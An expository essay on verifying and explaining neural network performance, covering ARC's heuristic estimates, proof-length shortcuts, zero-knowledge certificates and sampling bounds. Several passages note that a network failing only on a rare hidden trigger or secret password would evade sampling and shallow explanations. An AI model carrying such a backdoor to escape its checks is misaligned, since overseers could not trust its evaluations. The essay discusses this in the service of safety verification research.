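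ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, in which you assume there is no structure until someone points some out, and make the best estimate on that basis. For π, this means treating the digits as random and estimating that a tenth of them are zeros. The figures of 75%, 78.125% and 100% for the circuit are estimates of the same kind, each replacing the one before as someone notices more structure. ARC points out that interpretability researchers already reason like this. When they trace how one curve-detecting neuron in an image network feeds a later one, they assume without proof that no third neuron cancels the signal, unless somebody finds one that does.

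Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, tried the approach on the max-of-four network. His explanation roughly follows the cubic proof, but it estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. His estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds were. The cubic proof's bounds fall nearly five percentage points short of the true accuracy on average.

The drawback is that an estimate, unlike a sound verifier's bound, can be too high. How much to trust it depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for structure. Anyone who stopped at the pattern of NOTs would have underestimated how often the circuit outputs TRUE. If a network misbehaves only on a rare, hidden trigger, anyone who stopped early would overestimate its safety.

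### When a table is good enough

Under surprise accounting, ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation of a network that has memorized facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. An explanation based on how the network generalises is better than the table if its total is lower.

An explanation can be "good enough" here without improving on having no explanation. Listing the circuit's 256 outputs takes 256 bits and leaves no surprise, so the total is the same as with no explanation. For the 50,000 randomly labelled photographs, the total is about 166,096 bits with or without a table of the labels. Writing out a table only replaces bits of surprise with the same number of bits of explanation. That seems right for the labels themselves, which have no explanation. But working out how the network finds each label doesn't improve the score either, because it makes the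 labels no less surprising.

Facts about the world are a harder case. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of history, so an explanation of the network has to accept the pairing as a brute fact. But someone could also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, which is what safety researchers want explained. ARC hopes a good scoring rule will determine which facts are worth explaining without anyone having to draw a sharp line, but it doesn't have such a rule yet.

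### Bits relative to what?

The most serious objection to surprise accounting is that the number of bits depends on what you compare the circuit with. Noticing that the final gate is an OR counts as one bit only if AND and OR were the only options and equally likely. One reader pointed out that the count should also include the bits needed to specify which gate you mean, about four more for 15 gates. ARC replied that the example assumes a reference class in which every gate is randomly AND or OR and every wire randomly has a NOT or doesn't. It conceded that the choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to making the method precise, which it had not solved.

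Other reasonable choices give different totals. There are 16 possible two-input gates, one for each way of assigning outputs to the four input combinations. If the circuit could have used any of them, identifying the final gate would take four bits and matching each of the seven pairs would take another four, for a total of 32 instead of 23. In a reference class where most circuits consist of a half and its negation, the explanation would need almost no bits. Anything assumed in the choice of reference class adds no bits, just as the soundness argument adds nothing when Gross and colleagues count the length of a proof.

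It is also unclear what "the surprise of the explanation" should measure in a real network. There are at least three candidates:

- Description length is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down.
- Information gain is how far the explanation shifts the predicted values inside the network away from the naive prediction.
- Computing cost is the number of operations needed to get an estimate from the explanation.

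The first two agree for the circuit but can differ elsewhere. An explanation that lists which pairs of *m* internal values are correlated takes about *m*² bits to write down. If someone instead built an estimator with a single switch that makes it track every correlation, the explanation would be one bit long. The estimator would then be doing the work that the list did, which would show only in the amount of computation.

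Another reader asked whether the method was just minimum description length, an established method that picks the model with the smallest total when the model's length is added to the length of the data encoded with its help. ARC replied that the idea is the same but the problem is different. For the 256 input-output pairs, minimum description length would yield a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting takes the complicated circuit as given and aims to explain why it behaves like the simple one. Gross objected to "it computes max" as an explanation for much the same reason.

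A practical objection is that ARC already knew the circuit was always TRUE, whereas people usually want to find out whether a network is safe. ARC answers that one can start from a weaker claim that sampling can support, such as that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. The 23-bit explanation is probably also the best one for that claim, and anyone who found it would see that it covers all inputs.

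### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since adopted a more concrete test, described in *Competing with sampling* (2025). An estimator receives a network's weights and an explanation at most about as long as the weights, and must estimate the network's average output. It may run for as long as some chosen number of forward passes take, and its typical error must be no larger than the error from averaging that many random runs.

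The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not formally defined. The working rule in its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, the explanation predicts an average output of 0, and the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ, because it treats the runs as evidence only about those 100 inputs. If every output is 0 or 1, this is also the lower bound that a partial brute-force proof would give.

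As first stated, the test had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues closed the same loophole by requiring the verifier to be sound for every hint. ARC instead has the estimator answer a question drawn at random after the explanation is fixed. There are too many possible questions for the explanation to contain all the answers. The estimator doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. In one version of the test, a program builds the explanation while the network trains, and may use only about as much computation as the training does. This limits the search for an explanation, which counting only the length of a proof would not do.

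However, the new test does not require that people understand the explanation. ARC expects that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Passing the test would show that an algorithm can use the network's structure, but a person might learn nothing from the explanation.

The first detailed results are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the average of each neuron, how pairs of neurons vary together and, for more accuracy, how larger groups do. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a wide enough network, the method reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor equal to the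 network's width.

In their experiments with networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using as much computation as about 5,700 samples would need, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%, though so few samples would almost never include such an event.

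These networks are untrained, so they contain no learned mechanism for the method to find. Like interval propagation, the method follows the same steps for every network of the same shape. Beating sampling therefore doesn't prove that a method has interpreted the network, and neither does beating brute force. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to extend the method to trained networks, which ARC expects to be much harder.

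The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also opened the problem to outsiders, with prizes of at least $100,000. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) allowed any method but predicted that the best ones would avoid sampling entirely. But refined forms of sampling did best among the published entries from the first phase, which used networks with 32 layers, according to a participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026). Several teams used layer-by-layer estimates only to guide or correct their samples. With each doubling of depth, the error of one of ARC's own methods grew by a larger factor, rising from 3.1 to 11.8, and the method was unstable at 32 layers. One team put most of its effort into the analytic approach and called it "the wrong branch" in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026).

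This evidence is incomplete, because the leading entries were far more accurate than any published one and nobody had described how they worked. The networks were also unusually deep for their width. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that their methods' error depends on depth divided by width, which was 1/8 in the first phase. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) describes a second phase with networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, which lowers the ratio to 1/64 and should suit ARC's methods much better.

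For trained networks, ARC reports partial progress on the two-layer case where training changes only the last layer. It also concedes that it doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning learned structure into an explanation that an estimator can use. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the group in 2026, writes in *returning to arc* that good explanations of neural networks very likely exist. He sees a less than even chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time.

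## Proofs that move the work into the checker, the axioms or chance

Someone can get a short proof of a network's accuracy without learning anything about the network if they change what counts as a proof. Logicians and cryptographers know several ways to do this without giving up much certainty.

### One line that takes hours to check

The simplest way to shorten a proof is to leave the calculation to the checker. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), the best-known proof assistants, treat two expressions as equal if calculating them gives the same result. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, a user only has to cite the rule that everything equals itself. The checker calculates 2 + 2, gets 4 and accepts the proof.

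The same line works for much larger calculations. Suppose someone defines a function that runs the max-of-four network on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the right answers. The theorem that this function returns a particular number has a one-line proof, again that everything equals itself. The checker then has to carry out the 2⁴⁷ operations of the brute-force proof. That takes about four hours at ten billion operations a second, and proof assistants usually calculate more slowly than that. (Lean has a faster option, which compiles the calculation into machine code and accepts the result as an axiom, so anyone who relies on the proof has to trust the compiler too.)

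If proofs were measured by written length, brute force would be close to the best possible proof for any network. Gross therefore told Filan that a compact proof "needs to be in some first-order system", or else one has to measure checking time. In a first-order system, each line follows from earlier ones by a simple rule, so a long calculation can't count as a single step.

Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, includes a similar requirement in the definition of a proof. A computer must be able to check a proof in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length. The one-line proof doesn't meet this requirement. Increasing the sequence from four numbers to five doesn't lengthen the line, but it makes checking take more than 64 times as long.

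Even under this definition, translating a proof from one common system to another can easily square or cube its length, so Pudlak considers it natural to ignore polynomial differences when comparing proof systems. But the step from the cubic to the sub-cubic proofs is a polynomial difference, and it is the step that relied most on what the networks had learned. Gross and colleagues can detect it only because they count the operations of particular programs.

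Counting lines is no more reliable. In *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, Buss describes a version of arithmetic in which every theorem has a proof with the same small number of lines. For each theorem A, it has an axiom of the form "A, and *k* = *k*", where the number *k* encodes an ordinary proof of A. Dropping the second half gives A. But to confirm that the first line is an axiom, the checker has to decode *k* and check the ordinary proof. Buss calls this system "rather pathological", but it meets the usual requirement that a computer can recognise the axioms.

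*Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) quotes the logician Gottlob Frege's warning from 1893 that "the length of a proof ought not to be measured by the yard". Frege explained that anyone can make a proof look short by skipping steps. This does no harm if readers only want to be persuaded, but readers who want insight need every step. Frege was comparing two ways of writing out one argument, while Gross compares different arguments for the same claim, so Frege's apparent preference for long proofs doesn't conflict with Gross's preference for short ones.

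### Stronger axioms

Even when the rules for checking are fixed, a proof's length depends on the axioms. Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that some theorems have far shorter proofs in a stronger system of arithmetic than in a weaker one, and that no computable function limits the difference. For any computable function, such as 2ⁿ or a tower of *n* twos, some theorem has a proof of some length *n* in the stronger system, but its shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than the function's value at *n*.

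Gödel stated the result for proof length measured in steps, but never published a proof. Others later proved it for length measured in symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for steps.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski found a very short argument for the case where proof length is counted in symbols, and Pudlak reproduces it. Let T be the old axioms, and let A be a new axiom that T can't prove.

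1. Once A is an axiom, the statement "A or B" has a short proof for any B, because A alone implies it.
2. Suppose that some computable function limited how much longer proofs from T can be. Then if T proves "A or B" at all, it does so within a length that anyone can calculate in advance.
3. A computer could search all proofs up to that length and so decide whether T proves "A or B". That is the same as deciding whether B follows from T together with "not A".
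4. No computer can decide this for every B if T contains basic arithmetic. So there is no such function.

The argument requires only that T can't prove A, so any new axiom, however uninteresting, will shorten some proofs enormously.

A system can even shorten proofs without proving anything new about its subject. Gödel–Bernays set theory adds "classes", collections that may be too large to be sets, to the standard Zermelo–Fraenkel theory, but both prove exactly the same statements about sets. Pudlak showed that for a certain series of these statements, the shortest proof of the *n*th one grows no faster than a polynomial in *n* in Gödel–Bernays, but at least as fast as some fixed power of a tower of *n* twos in Zermelo–Fraenkel. A tower of five twos, 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), has nearly 20,000 digits.

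A brute-force proof is always available for a network, and its length is easy to calculate. New axioms can't save more than that length, though the saving could still be large when the inputs are long. The examples above are statements about proofs and sets, and it is unclear whether stronger axioms would ever help with a real network.

Adding "this network has an accuracy of 99.92%" to the axioms shortens the proof to one line. This hides the work in the axioms, just as the verifier that stores a copy of one network hides it in the checker. So the lengths of two proofs are comparable only if both use the same axioms and nobody chose those axioms with the network in mind.

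The speed-up theorem also complicates Gross's wish to compare existing proofs with the best possible ones. Even if someone showed that a network's performance has no short proof from the usual axioms, a plausible extra axiom might allow one. Pudlak calls such results "rather disturbing" for the broader project of showing that particular theorems have only long proofs.

### A short proof that a long proof exists

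In 1971 Rohit Parikh found a related gap within a single system. The clearest example is a self-referential statement S: "S has no proof in ordinary arithmetic shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

If S had a proof of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, arithmetic could also prove that this proof exists, which would refute S and make arithmetic inconsistent. So if arithmetic is consistent, S is true and its shortest proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. One can prove S by listing every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and checking that none of them proves S, but this brute-force proof is far too long for anyone to write out.

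There is nevertheless a short proof that S is provable. If S has a short proof, it is provable, and if it has none, the long search proves it. This argument doesn't assume that arithmetic is consistent. According to Buss, Parikh showed that the gap in length between proving a statement and proving that it is provable can exceed any primitive recursive function, a class that includes towers of exponentials.

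Anyone who trusts arithmetic will accept S based on the short proof, even though it contains none of the checks in the long one. So comparing proof lengths can give a completely different result if a proof that a claim is provable counts as a proof of the claim. For networks, the equivalent would be a short proof that a brute-force run would end in a certain score, and cryptographers have built something close to this.

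### Certifying a network that nobody may see

Companies often publish accuracy figures for networks whose weights they keep secret, and customers have no way to confirm them. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that certifies such figures:

1. The company publishes a hash of the weights, a short string calculated from them that in practice identifies them. This commits the company to one network.
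2. It runs the network on a public dataset.
3. For each answer, it produces a certificate that a network with this hash gives this output for this input. As *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) explains, the calculation of the hash is itself part of what the certificate covers, so the company can't run one network and publish the hash of another.
4. It bundles the certificates, or combines them into one that reveals only the accuracy.

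A customer can later ask for a certificate that the same network produced a particular answer, which makes it hard for the company to switch to a cheaper network.

Some calculations can be checked without repeating them, and matrix multiplication is a simple example. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices A and B by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. To check a claim that the product is C, the checker can choose a random list of numbers *r*, multiply B by *r*, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times *r*. That takes three million multiplications. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/*p*, which is negligible for a large prime.

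The PCP theorem, proved by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues in 1992, extends this idea to whole proofs. Pudlak explains that a checker can confirm a proof with high probability by reading only a constant number of randomly chosen bits. The proof must be written in a redundant form, so that a mistake anywhere affects a large part of the text. The company first commits to this text with a hash, so it can't change the text after learning which bits the checker will read. To avoid exchanging messages with the checker, many systems use the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which replaces the checker's random choices with ones computed from a hash of what the company has already committed to. Current systems use more efficient variants of these ideas.

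A zero-knowledge certificate also hides the weights. It mixes in random numbers so that the visible parts reveal nothing except that the claim is true. The precise requirement is that someone who didn't know the weights could produce certificates that look just the same, if they were allowed to fix the checker's random choices beforehand. Whatever a reader can work out from a real certificate, they could therefore have worked out from one made without the weights. This is an unilluminating proof by design, and cryptographers can prove that it is unilluminating. (In the system that South and colleagues built, it still gives away the general architecture.)

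### What the certificates cost

The table shows results for certificates that cover one run of a network. The first two rows come from South and colleagues. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports the third, which is for zkLLM, a specialised system from 2024.

| Network | Weights | Time to produce | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 21 kB | 0.02 s |
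| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB | 2.69 s |
| Llama-2-7B, a larger language model | 7 billion | 388.3 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s |

Llama-2-7B has 28,000 times as many weights as nanoGPT, but its certificate is about a quarter of the size. If each weight takes two bytes, the certificate is about 76,000 times smaller than the network. Gross's target for a good explanation was that checking it should take as much work as reading every weight and data point once, but here the checker doesn't read the weights at all. The difference between the last two rows comes from progress in cryptography, and perhaps better hardware, not from a better understanding of Llama.

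For small networks, the certificates don't save the checker any work. One run of nanoGPT takes about 51 million operations, or 5 milliseconds at ten billion operations per second, so checking the certificate takes roughly 500 times as long as running the network. A single machine would need about 322 days to produce certificates for 10,000 one-word answers, and a customer would need seven and a half hours to check them one by one. Running the network on all 10,000 questions would take under a minute. The customer accepts the extra work because the weights are secret.

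A single proof covering a whole dataset can avoid this repetition. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes an earlier system, zkDT, that produces such proofs for decision trees, which classify an input by a series of simple tests. zkDT took 250 seconds to produce a 287 kB proof of a tree's accuracy on 5,000 photographs.

A proof that takes up fewer bytes can also take longer to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* compares zkLLM with a method in which the checker examines only the values along randomly chosen paths through the network. This method's certificates take up 3.4 MB, about 19 times as much as zkLLM's, but the checker needs only 12 milliseconds, about 190 times less than for zkLLM.

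In some systems the proof's length hardly depends on the network, so it can't measure how well anyone understands that network. *NanoZK* (2026) certifies a language model layer by layer, using about 7 kB for each layer whatever its width, at least up to 768 numbers. Hashes of the values passed between layers link the certificates. Each certificate covers an exact calculation, so errors don't build up from layer to layer as they do in the crosscoder proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) goes further, with certificates of constant size for every model.

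These certificates also prove less than the performance bounds in earlier sections. They cover only the questions in one dataset, which may be a poor sample of the inputs the network will receive in use. They also apply only to a version of the network whose values are rounded to integers, because the cryptography works with integers.

### Why cryptographers call them arguments

A succinct certificate isn't sound in the sense that a performance bound requires, because valid-looking certificates for false claims exist.

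The hash shows why, because many different networks must share the same one. A typical hash has 256 bits and so can take 2²⁵⁶ values, while even the tiny max-of-four network has 8,320 weights, which at 32 bits each allow 2²⁶⁶²⁴⁰ combinations. Someone who found an accurate network and an inaccurate one with the same hash could certify the first and sell the second. Similarly, for some false texts the Fiat–Shamir hash happens to pick out only bits that look correct.

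The certificates are trustworthy only if finding such cases is computationally infeasible. For a good 256-bit hash, the best general attack needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find two inputs with the same hash, which is far beyond any existing computer. But nobody has proved that no faster attack exists, and such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. Cryptographers therefore call these certificates "arguments" and keep the word "proof" for systems that resist a cheating prover with unlimited computing power.

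This assumption conflicts with the convention of not counting the work of finding a proof. An unlimited search would also find forgeries, so a short certificate is evidence only if forging one takes too much computation, and then the work of finding has to count. The checker can avoid the conflict by repeating the whole calculation, but then the proof is as long as a brute-force one.

### About 69,100 random inputs

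Sampling is much simpler and needs no cryptography. The checker runs the network on random inputs and counts the right answers. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) gives the number of inputs needed.

Let *a* be the true accuracy and *n* the number of independent random inputs. Let X be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The danger is that the sample flatters the network, with a score of at least *a* + ε. For any positive number *s*, this happens exactly when e^(*s* × the sum of all the X − *a*) is at least e^(*sn*ε). A positive quantity can reach a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level, so

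P(score ≥ *a* + ε) ≤ e^(−*sn*ε) × (average of e^(*s*(X − *a*)))ⁿ.

The average on the right is at most e^(*s*²/8). To see this, take its logarithm as a function of *s*. The function and its slope are both zero at *s* = 0, and its second derivative is the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1, which is never more than ¼. The probability is therefore at most e^(−*sn*ε + *ns*²/8). This is smallest at *s* = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting it equal to δ, the risk that the checker is willing to take, gives

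*n* = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a risk of one in a million (δ = 10⁻⁶), *n* is 13.8155/0.0002, or about 69,100. If the network gets 99.9% of the sample right, the checker can report an accuracy of at least 98.9%.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights or possible inputs, so a larger network makes each run take more computation but doesn't require more runs. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, sampling takes about 1/243 of the work of brute force, but still far more work than the cubic proof. With 20 numbers, brute force is infeasible, while sampling still takes about 69,100 runs and gives a much tighter bound than the cubic proof.

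If a proof could have a small risk of error, sampling would provide a short, tight and completely unilluminating proof for almost any network. This is why ARC uses sampling as the baseline its estimates have to beat.

The checker also has to draw the sample itself, and only after the network is fixed. A hint that lists 69,100 inputs proves nothing about the rest, since whoever wrote it could have searched for inputs that the network gets right. A company that saw the sample before fixing its network could train the network on those inputs.

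### Failures too rare to sample

With a margin of one percentage point, the network could still fail on one input in a hundred. A perfect score allows a tighter bound. If a network errs on a share *q* of inputs, the chance that it makes no mistake in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−*qn*). After 69,100 perfect runs, the checker can conclude that *q* is below 0.02%, with the same one-in-a-million risk of being wrong.

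Sampling easily misses rarer failures. A network that fails on one input in a million has a 93% chance of a perfect score on 69,100 inputs. To rule out such a failure rate at the same risk, the checker would need a perfect score on about 13.8 million inputs, and for a failure rate of one in a billion, on 13.8 billion. A failure triggered by a secret password might be so rare in ordinary use that no practical sample would include it. Filan suggested that the reason to want proofs is that a model may behave very badly on some hard-to-find set of inputs, and Gross agreed that a proof has to "handle all the edge cases".

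Sampling also can't reduce the risk δ to zero, though lowering it from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the number of runs. A risk that small hardly matters for most purposes, and a computer fault may well be more likely. Sampling's tendency to miss rare failures is a much more serious limitation.

Filan also suggested using samples inside a proof to deal with the leftovers that ruined the shortest max-of-four proofs. A checker could calculate some randomly chosen entries of the product of the four matrices and confirm that they are small, instead of calculating the whole product. Gross called this "a great approach" and had been looking for someone to work on it with. He thought a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like causal scrubbing, with computation counted both for the explanation and for the test of whether it fits the network. He hadn't worked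 out how to combine samples from different paths through a network, which may share some matrices.

Such a hybrid would still use an interpretation for the main part of the network, so it could be more illuminating than sampling whole runs. But it could still miss rare failures. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the attention table has 2.5 billion entries. If 69,100 random entries are all small, the checker can conclude that fewer than 0.02% of the entries are large, but that still allows nearly 500,000 pairs of tokens for which the network might attend to the wrong one.

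## Which rules would exclude the shortcuts

The definition of a performance proof leaves several things open, such as what counts toward its length and which networks a verifier has to handle. The shortcuts exploit these gaps. Six rules would each close some of them:

- Full cost: everyone agrees on the proof system in advance, and the length includes the checking time, the hint and the soundness argument.
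- Transfer: one verifier must work on many separately trained networks and on problems of growing size.
- Cap: the cost must be close to the number of parameters plus the number of data points.
- Matching: the proof must go through an idealized model that corresponds to the network part by part.
- Alteration: the proof must fail on a network that behaves the same but lacks the claimed mechanism.
- Stronger statement: the proof must cover a wider distribution of inputs, or the network's response to interventions on its internal values.

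The table applies the rules to nine proofs from earlier sections. Its last column covers only statements about interventions.

| Proof | Explains the mechanism? | Full cost | Transfer | Cap | Matching | Alteration | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying all 3,481 additions modulo 59 | no | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| One forward pass under a built-in symmetry | no | passes | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
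| Interval bounds on a network trained to fit them | no | passes | mixed | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Verifier that stores one network | no | fails | fails | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Cryptographic certificate | no | fails | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Sub-cubic proof for the largest of four numbers | partly | passes | passes | passes | mixed | fails | passes |
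| Integral argument for modular addition | yes | passes | mixed | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Learned symmetry in group multiplication | yes | passes | mixed | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| 23 checks on the always-true circuit | yes | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |

No single rule passes all the proofs that explain something and fails all those that don't.

### Counting every cost

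The full-cost rule excludes proofs that only look short, such as one-line proofs by calculation and proofs for the verifier that stores one network. It also excludes cryptographic certificates and random samples, because both can support a false claim.

The rule has two drawbacks. It excludes every probabilistic method, including ones that would use an interpretation for most of the network and samples for the rest. It also penalises explanations that rely on deep mathematics. If a verifier uses a theorem with a thousand-page proof, all thousand pages count against the first network it checks, even though the theorem can be reused for every later network. A fairer version would spread the length of the soundness argument over all the networks the verifier handles, which would require deciding which networks to include.

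Moving the work into training, where it isn't counted, evades the rule. Certified training does this when it produces a network that fits interval bounds. Requiring the network to be final before the search for a proof begins would prevent this. Enumeration and built-in symmetry would still pass, because they really do take little work.

### Other networks and larger problems

Requiring a verifier to work on other networks trained in the same way excludes one that only stores the answer, as long as the test networks are trained after the verifier is final. But this rule can also reject a true explanation, because networks trained in the same way may work differently. Requiring the verifier to handle growing problem sizes excludes enumeration.

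In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), for example, studied ten training runs of a small language model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in their random seed. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence containing two names, one of them repeated, with the name that was not repeated. The networks were 91% to 99% accurate. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carried the answer. The smallest set had one head in two runs, two heads in four runs, and three heads in three runs. In the last run, the smallest set they found had five heads.

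A verifier based on the idea that one head carries the answer could therefore describe two of these networks correctly and fail on the other eight. The mechanism can also change within a run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the smallest set of heads they found changed size twelve times and ended at five.

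One remedy is to put what differs between networks in the hint, as the verifier for group multiplication does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend looking for the level of description that stays the same across training runs. They cite work in which the algorithm remained fairly consistent while the components carrying it out changed. A verifier for that algorithm could transfer between networks if each hint specified the components.

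The rule is also easy to evade, because a verifier can contain several strategies and use whichever gives the best bound. On its own, the rule favours proofs that depend little on what a network has learned, since these transfer best. For example, the single check under a built-in symmetry works on every network with that architecture. Making the problem larger doesn't help with a language model either, because its task has no obvious larger version.

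### A cap at parameters plus data

Gross's target for a good explanation was a proof that processes every parameter and every data point about once. He told Filan that the integral argument roughly achieves this for the layer it covers. Once a proof needs only that much computation, he said, most of the remaining work is establishing that the explanation fits the particular network. He thinks most existing interpretations are far from that point.

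The cap gives odd results. The network for group multiplication has about 46,000 weights in its simplest form and 14,400 possible inputs, so its cap is about 60,600 steps. The verifier of Wu and colleagues takes roughly 1.8 million steps, 30 times the cap, so the rule excludes one of the most informative proofs available. Yet it easily allows a proof that reads the weights of a symmetrical network once.

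The cap also depends on what counts as data. If the possible inputs count, a model that finds the largest of four numbers has 16.8 million of them, so the cap is about 2²⁴ operations. The cubic proof by Gross and colleagues is twice that length, and their sub-cubic proof is an eighth of it. With twenty numbers, the cap rises to 2¹²⁰, which is too high to exclude any proof that anyone could run. If only the parameters count, the cap falls to 8,320, and even the shortest of their proofs with a useful bound are hundreds of times longer.

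A model's architecture can bring a proof closer to the cap without any new understanding. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, so each input uses only a fraction of its weights. It has between 600 and 700 billion parameters, but Gross estimated that brute force on it takes about as much computation as on a model with 40 billion.

### Matching the network to an idealized model

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a suitable definition of matching "part by part", called constructive abstraction. The network's internal variables are sorted into groups, one for each variable in a simpler model. The simpler model counts as an abstraction of the network if changing a group corresponds systematically to changing the matching variable.

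Enumeration, interval bounds and built-in symmetry all fail this test because they offer no simpler model. But a copy of the network matches it perfectly, so the verifier that stores one network passes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the network is already a causal model of itself, so abstraction is pointless without simplicity. Requiring the idealized model to be smaller helps only a little, because rounding every weight to a few bits gives a much smaller model that matches the original at every neuron and is just as hard to understand.

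The rule also excludes good proofs that don't compare the network with anything else. For example, the 23 checks on the always-true circuit compare its two halves with each other, and the toy verifier in the first section reads the mechanism directly from the weights. An explanation may also divide up the computation differently from the network's own layers and neurons. Gross raised this problem about measuring an explanation by how many network components it includes, because that measure ties the explanation to the network's architecture.

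### Why a bound is silent about mechanism

None of the rules so far changes what the proof has to establish, which is a bound on the network's average score. That score depends only on the network's outputs. If two networks give the same output on every input, they have the same average score, and any valid bound for one is valid for the other, even if their mechanisms differ. A proof of the bound therefore doesn't have to identify the mechanism that produced the outputs.

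He and colleagues construct an exact pair of this kind. One is a recurrent network, in which signals travel in loops among four noisy units, and the other is a chain in which signals move only forwards. For every input, the two have the same probability of each output at the moment they respond. But the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, while the chain has zero. Integrated information measures how far a system's parts work as a whole, and some researchers link it to consciousness.

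Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that moment cannot distinguish the recurrent network from the forward-only one, however many are run. But if the network is the recurrent one, recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in its favour after about 17 trials. He and colleagues also prove that for every recurrent network and any chosen response time, some forward-only network produces the same outputs.

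The argument doesn't refute the hypothesis about short proofs, because a verifier reads the weights, and two networks with the same behaviour can therefore have proofs of very different lengths. In the interval example, a network that computed x₂ as B − A was hard to verify, while one that passed x₂ through unchanged would have been easy. The argument does show that any information about the mechanism has to come from the limit on length. When a short method works for both twins, as enumeration does when there are few inputs, the limit provides no information about the mechanism.

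### Altering the mechanism but keeping the behaviour

The alteration rule tests a verifier on two networks that have the same outputs but different mechanisms. Enumeration fails because it gives both the same bound. The cubic and sub-cubic proofs also fail, since they would accept a network that attends equally to all four numbers. The group-multiplication verifier does better, because it returned 0% for many networks that were always right but did not follow the claimed mechanism.

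The verifier that stores one network also passes the first test, since it returns 0% whenever any weight changes. Catching it requires a second test that changes the weights but not the mechanism. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the mechanism the same. A good verifier should still give about the same bound, but the one with the stored copy returns 0%.

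Interval bounds pass the alteration test because they depend on how the network computes its output, but they show only that large contributions don't cancel.

A more deliberate evasion is to add a useless check. A verifier could test whether the network attends mostly to the largest number, return 0% if it doesn't, and otherwise run the network on every input. This verifier is sound and fails when the claimed mechanism is missing, but the check contributes nothing to the bound.

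A criterion from the physicist David Deutsch helps here. Deutsch argued that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without making it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a formula. They give each explanation E the score

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E,

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the observed data. E is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. Deleting the useless check would leave the accuracy the same and reduce the complexity, so the verifier with the check is easy to vary.

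The mean+diff trick may also fail this criterion, because it would remain valid with other numbers in place of the averages. If medians worked equally well, that part of the proof would be easy to vary. But whether an explanation is hard to vary depends on how one measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the right measure an open question.

### What the Explanatory Virtues Framework concludes

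The formula belongs to a broader framework in which Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine four philosophical accounts of good explanations. They first require an explanation to be causal-mechanistic, meaning it gives a continuous, step-by-step chain of causes inside the network. They then grade it on qualities such as how simple it is, how well it predicts new observations, and whether it unifies many cases.

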